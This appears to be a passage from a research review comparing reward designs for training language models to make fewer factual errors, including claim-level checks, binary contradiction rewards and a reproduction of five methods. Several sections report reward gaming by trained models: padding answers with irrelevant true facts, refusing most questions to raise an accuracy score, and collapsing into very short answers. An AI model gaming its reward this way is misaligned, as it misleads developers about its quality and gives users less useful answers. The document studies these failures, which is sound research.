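The reward model trained on overall ratings predicted people's ratings of new images better than the one trained on detailed feedback, even with the same number of training images. Its advantage was larger at equal cost, because Collins and colleagues assumed that each attribute score cost as much as an overall rating. When people compared the images each model had selected, they chose the overall-rating model's image 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's 24.9%, and were unsure 49.5% of the time, so the detailed feedback brought no practical benefit, though it may not have made the selections worse.

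The assumed prices for the detailed feedback were probably too high. In the same study, people took 53 seconds to make an overall comparison and 186 seconds to compare images on all eight quality attributes, which is 3.5 times as long rather than eight times. Correcting the prices would narrow the gap at equal cost, but it wouldn't explain why the detailed model also did worse with equal numbers of images.

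A second experiment suggests an explanation. Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule based on three attributes, and found that detailed feedback helped when it covered the attributes the rule used. A reward model trained on those three attributes beat one trained only on the rule's final output. Adding irrelevant attributes helped little, and using only irrelevant ones made the results much worse.

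Feedback on factual errors is closer to this second experiment when the goal is to state fewer falsehoods, because the truth of the individual claims determines the result. It is closer to the first when the goal is to predict which answer people will prefer overall. The study gives reason not to assume that more detail is always better, but it is only indirect evidence about error spans, because the attributes describe the whole image and nobody marked where anything was wrong.

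### No comparison at equal cost

No study in this section compared a model trained on located factual errors with one trained on a larger number of whole-response factuality labels bought with the same real budget. Collins and colleagues come closest in design, but they assumed their prices, and their detailed labels did not locate errors. For factual errors, the nearest match is Wu and colleagues, who spent about the same annotation time on each kind of feedback but changed several other things at once.

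This gap hardly matters for a developer who already checks every claim. Recording where the errors are takes almost no extra work, and both Mask-DPO and BALTO got better results from the same checks than whole-response training did. Whether to pay for those checks at all is a harder decision. It depends on how quickly a model improves with more cheap whole-response labels, and the only curve here showing that is from Yu and colleagues, for images.

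Their eleven-to-one ratio allows a rough estimate of the time human feedback would take. In the study by Wu and colleagues, marking and rewriting one response took as long as six comparisons based on the same reading. At that rate, 200 corrections would take as long as 1,200 comparisons, or a little over half the time needed for the 2,200 comparisons that produced a similar error rate. But this estimate combines times from one task with training results from another, and it assumes that annotators correct the text. Annotators who only marked the errors would save the time spent rewriting, but the model would lose what seems to have been the most useful part of the feedback.

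## Training experiments: many claim checks versus one check of the response

A developer may be able to save money by not checking each claim if the training method reduces every response to one number anyway. Most of the methods below give the model a single reward or preference per response, so their results don't show whether locating errors helps. To produce that number, some methods need dozens of verifier calls per response and others need one, while the cheapest uses two small scoring models and no searches.

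### A reward built from claim counts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues check the most. For a response with $T$ claims, of which $F$ have support, their reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu w$$

where $w$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the starting model's own answer, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. A response in the wrong format gets −1. In the main version, $\mu$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0, which switches off the detail term. The precision term still slightly favours longer answers: at 90% precision, a response with 10 claims gets 0.82 and one with 30 gets 0.87.

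They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate its own most accurate answers, then continued with DPO or GRPO. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. For the win rates, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the starting model.

| Training after imitation | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (no training) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Nothing further | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
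| DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance (main version) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three terms | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

Rewarding precision and detail gave the best factuality figures and the worst win rate. The model had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about him, then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 11 points.

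DPO reached almost the same precision as the main version. Its win rate was lower, but that may be less because of DPO than because the team chose the preference pairs by precision and length, without considering relevance.

Training used about 4,000 prompts with four responses each, so 16,000 responses had to be checked. At roughly 40 claims per response, that meant 640,000 claims, each needing its own search and verdict. The team cut the checking time from two minutes per response to under five seconds by running the calls in parallel, but the number of calls stayed the same. Checking occupied 32 H100 processors, as many as the training. No human checked the final answers, and VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the test scores, although with different underlying models.

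### One pass for contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the claim checks with one verifier call per response, a method they call Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). Before training, they searched Google once for each prompt, using an existing answer as the query, and stored up to ten web pages. During training, a program picked the eight stored passages most relevant to each new response, and the verifier, Qwen3-32B, read them together with the response. The reward was 0 if the verifier found any contradiction and 1 if it found none.

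Suppose the stored passages say that Ilse Varnholt moved to Aarhus in 1908 and died in Bergen. A biography that says she moved there in 1912 and died in Oslo gets 0, and so does one that corrects only the year. A biography with both facts right gets 1, even if it leaves out her work on mosses. It would still get 1 if it added an invented prize that the passages don't mention.

Ignoring claims that the evidence doesn't mention leaves some fabrications unpenalized, but it avoids VeriScore's tendency to reject true claims. It also makes a yes/no reward more practical for long answers. Before training, Qwen3-8B's biographies contained an average of 30 claims, about 21 of them unsupported. A rule that required support for every claim would have given almost all the biographies a reward of 0, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of identical rewards.

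The team also trained with DPO and with a claim-based reward, the share of a response's claims that VeriScore rated as supported. That reward used up to four passages of 256 tokens for each claim, so a response with 20 claims could require about 20,000 tokens of evidence. Binary RAR used eight passages of 512 tokens for the whole response, or about 4,000 tokens. In practice, Binary RAR ran two to four times as fast, depending on response length.

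The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The first three columns give the percentage of unsupported claims, and the fourth gives the percentage of short factual questions answered wrongly. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model chooses Qwen3-8B's answers to general requests over a reference model's, adjusted for answer length.

| Training | Biographies | Other topics | Average | Short questions | AlpacaEval |
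|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| Claim-based reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

On long answers, Binary RAR's advantage over the claim-based reward came almost entirely from biographies. The advantage was larger for the smaller Qwen3-4B, with 37.7% of claims unsupported under Binary RAR and 46.9% under the claim-based reward. If anything, the test favoured the claim-based reward, because it counted unsupported claims as errors and Binary RAR had been trained only against contradictions.

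After training, the biographies fell from 30.0 claims to 13.6, mostly because the model dropped wrong claims. The number of correct claims hardly changed, going from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, the number of checks probably explains little of the gap between the two rewards. Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the full reward because that answer contradicts nothing, while a reward for supported claims has no claims to count. After training with Binary RAR, the model declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When told to guess, it did as well as before training, so it had not lost knowledge.

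The AlpacaEval comparison is less convincing. As described, the claim-based reward had no relevance term, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found necessary to stop the model from padding its answers. The 42.2 could therefore be due more to the missing term than to a weakness of claim checking. Chen, Asai and colleagues also used their general benchmarks to decide when to stop training, so those scores are somewhat optimistic.

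Neither reward told the model where its errors were, so the result is no evidence against marking spans or sentences.

### Why a single yes or no was enough

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried three intermediate rewards. The first made the VeriScore result binary, giving a reward of 1 if at least half the claims in a response were supported. The trained model's general answers still got worse, so making the reward binary was not enough to prevent the decline. The second reward was the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. The model increased this reward by making true but less relevant statements, which also lowered its AlpacaEval score.

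The third experiment is the closest comparison because it kept the single verifier call and changed only the scale. The verifier rated each response from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly. However, the rating mostly reflected the verifier's confidence that the response contained an error. A response with three obvious errors and one with ten could both get a 1. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a reward based on the number of errors, which in theory carries much more information than a yes/no verdict.

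Binary RAR has its own weakness, because the easiest way for a model to avoid contradictions is to say very little. The only protection is the KL penalty, a standard part of GRPO that lowers the reward as the model drifts from its starting version. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the model collapsed into short, uninformative answers. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. But the main Qwen3-8B run did not collapse, although the paper lists its weight as 0.001, so a safe value may depend on the model or on when training stops. A developer using this reward would need to monitor answer length.

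### A second team's results with both rewards

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained five models with each of the two rewards as baselines for their own method. Their claim-based reward included the detail and relevance terms, which makes the comparison fairer. The table gives VeriScore F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over five benchmarks. Recall here depends on the number of supported claims.

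| Model | Before training | Claim-based reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Scores under the two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and neither reward is consistently better. The evaluation also used VeriScore, which gave the claim-based reward an advantage because it relies on the same kind of measurement.

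Both rewards helped the Llama models by getting them to state more facts, with about the same proportion of errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, recall rose from 67.7% to about 81% with either reward. Precision was 62.9% before training, 63.0% with the claim-based reward and 62.6% with Binary RAR.

These results are hard to reconcile with the original ones. On biographies, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that Binary RAR raised the share of supported claims in Qwen3-8B's answers from 24% to 54%. Luo and colleagues found that the share fell from 31% to 30% with the same model and reward. The two teams used different training prompts and scoring models, and the amount of training or the strength of the KL penalty may have differed too. Teams also tend to tune baselines less than their own methods. Whatever the cause, developers can't count on either reward to cut unsupported claims by 24 points.

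Luo and colleagues' own method instead checks the claims in each step of the model's reasoning and labels the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to rely only on the reliable steps, without adding information. The model learns to imitate both the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer. Training on 5,000 prompts raised Qwen3-8B's F1 to 69.1 and its precision from 60% to 71%, but lowered its recall from 79% to 73%.

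Removing either part made the results worse, but the rewritten answers mattered more. On Qwen3-14B, the full method scored an average of 73.1. Without the reliability labels it scored 69.7, and without the rewrites 68.0, barely above the untrained model's 67.5. This fits the earlier finding that human corrections were valuable mainly because they supplied better text. Here GPT-5 used the claim checks to identify what to remove, which seems to have been a better use for them than averaging them into a reward. However, VeriScore again provided both the training labels and the test scores, and the two baselines had no help from GPT-5.

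### Five methods on one base model

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an independent reproduction of five factuality training methods, including FactAlign and the claim-based reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. Binary RAR was not among them. They first tried to repeat each method's published results, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five and tested the resulting models on the same prompts.

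None of the published results reproduced in full. FactAlign, Huang and Chen's method, adds sentence labels to whole-response labels. Their released model scored 2.68 points above its starting model on F1@100 (95% interval 1.28 to 4.15). When Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model themselves, its score fell by 2.64 points, compared with a published gain of 24.8. They had left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen mixed in. The original paper had also found a small loss without those data, so the gain seems to depend on more than the factuality labels.

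KnowRL, which trains models on short questions, showed how a score can improve while the model becomes less useful. Its released model's accuracy on 500 questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but this measure excludes refusals. The model refused 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. KnowRL's reward gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the chance of being right is above two-thirds.

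The next table shows the results of the common test on 490 biographies. In the last column, F1 counts only claims that are relevant to the prompt. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences from the untrained model.

| Method | What training rewards | Claims | Precision | Relevant F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.6 | 35.1% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | Preference pairs ranked by share of supported claims | 23.5 | 33.8% | 0.324 |
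| FactAlign | Good or bad labels for responses and sentences | 27.1 | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, and refusals over wrong answers | 29.8 | 28.1%* | 0.291* |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims and relevance | 25.4 | 34.2% | 0.342* |
| FAITH | Short answers that match what the model seems to know | 0.6 | 37.4% | 0.036* |

FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 is the only meaningful improvement, and it is not significant if the target number of claims in F1 is 23 instead of 20. FAITH has the highest precision because its average biography is three words long. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, FactGRPO lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH about 25, while the other three stayed close to the untrained model.

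Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favour length, format or brevity more than factuality. FactGRPO's reward is the clearest example. When an early version of the model was asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, it replied that it had no information and described the Shaolin Temple instead. This answer scored 0.84 on the precision term, while a typical biography from the untrained model, with 12.0 of its 27.6 claims supported, would score 0.42. Being more relevant than the reference answer adds at most 0.1, far too little to reverse the order.

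The model had not clearly learned to exploit this weakness, though. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, the low end of the 36% to 46% range across the methods that produced long answers. With longer training, the model might have exploited the reward more, as the model that wrote about immigration law did.

The short training runs are also the main reason not to treat the reproduction as a refutation. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, 11% of the original number, and its reward hardly rose. For the common test, the team trained small add-on matrices called LoRA adapters instead of all the model's weights. They ran each method once, so they could not measure variation between runs, and they relied on automatic scoring. The team also trained FLAME on answers from an older and larger model, although its design calls for answers from the model being trained.

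Even so, two independent teams have trained Llama-3.1-8B models with the claim-based reward and found little improvement in precision. Luo and colleagues measured a gain of 0.1 points over five benchmarks. In their first run, Amatya and colleagues measured gains of 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general factual requests. The original paper reports gains of about 20 points on each. The published figures seem to show what the method's inventors can achieve with a full-scale run, and a smaller project will probably achieve less.

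### Preference pairs from cheap metrics

When the evidence is already available, a developer may not need a large verifier at all. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, trained models to write one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. Their method needs only the source texts:

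1. The model writes two very similar summaries of each text.
2. Two small scoring models rate both summaries. One measures how close a summary's meaning is to the source, and the other whether the source implies it.
3. If the two scorers prefer different summaries, the pair is discarded.
4. DPO trains the model on the remaining pairs.

They generated 1,000 pairs per model and dataset, and discarded 27% to 37% of them. Labelling 1,000 pairs takes 4,000 runs of small models, with no searches or claim extraction. The results below are for news articles and were measured with AlignScore, which automatically scores consistency with the source and was not used in training.

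| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BART (0.4 billion parameters) | 61.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 59.7 | 75.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) | 86.1 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (7 billion) | 82.5 | 83.2 |

The older models improved a lot, while the newer ones had less room to improve. BART scored 71.4 or 79.7 with one scorer, depending on which was used, 78.5 with both scorers and no filter, and 86.6 with both scorers and the filter. The second scorer was therefore useful mainly for identifying unreliable labels. But on the Reddit posts, the filter lowered GPT-J's score from 95.6 to 93.7 when the pairs were most similar.

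Pairs of similar summaries also worked better than pairs of different ones. When BART's second summary came from random sampling and shared much less of the first one's wording, the score reached only 72.0. This result agrees with the studies of edited responses.

The method has a narrower use than the others because its scorers compare a summary with a supplied text. Without such a text, they couldn't check a claim about where a botanist died. The summaries are also one sentence long, so a label for the whole summary is a sentence label, and most of the problem of finding the error doesn't arise. When GPT-4o-mini compared summaries for overall quality, it usually picked the original models' versions, partly because the trained models left out details. Ye and colleagues did not compare their pairs with labels from a stronger verifier, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost by using the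 cheap labels.

### What the extra verifier calls bought

The two runs by Chen, Asai and colleagues come close to a comparison at equal checking time, although they weren't planned that way. Binary RAR trained for about 2,000 steps with 128 responses each, or about 256,000 checks. The team stopped the claim-based run after 1,000 steps because the model's general answers were getting worse. Binary RAR was two to four times as fast, so checking twice as many responses should have taken no longer than the claim-based run's checking, and perhaps only half as long. It still left fewer unsupported claims on both Qwen models. Luo and colleagues, using a more complete claim-based reward, found no consistent difference in truthfulness between the two methods.

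In the BALTO experiments by Li and colleagues, rewarding the share of supported claims produced slightly more error-free responses than rewarding a yes/no verdict on the whole response, and fewer answers became shorter. Claims were checked against a supplied document. Counting supported claims may be more useful in that setting because a claim missing from the document is an error, whereas a claim missing from a few web pages may still be true.

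A developer who only wants one reward per response therefore has little reason to pay for claim checks on the open web, at least until a single check of the whole response has proved inadequate. Claim checks are easier to justify when the training method uses the individual verdicts, as BALTO does by penalising incorrect words and Luo and colleagues do by removing unreliable content from an answer.
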